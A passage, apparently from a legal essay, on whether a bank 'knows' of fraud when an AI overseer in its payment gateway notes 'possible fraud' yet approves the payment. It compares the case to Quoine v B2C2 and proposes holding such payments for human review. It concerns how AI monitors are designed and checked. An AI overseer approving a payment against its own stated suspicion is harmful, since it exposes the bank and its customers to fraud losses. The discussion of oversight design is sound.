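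The case would be harder if the overseer had noted "account details changed two days ago, possible fraud" and approved the payment anyway. If no person had read the note, it is unclear whether the bank knew of the suspicion in the legal sense. The closest precedent may be *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Automated programs had traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price, and the court had to decide whether one side knew that the other was making a mistake. The majority looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the program.

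That approach suits a program with fixed rules but works badly for an overseer, because nobody who built the model could have known what it would write about this invoice. Until a court decides such a case, the bank should assume it may have to answer for whatever its overseer writes. The gateway could hold any payment where the overseer's notes mention possible fraud, even if the overseer approved it, and send the notes to a person.
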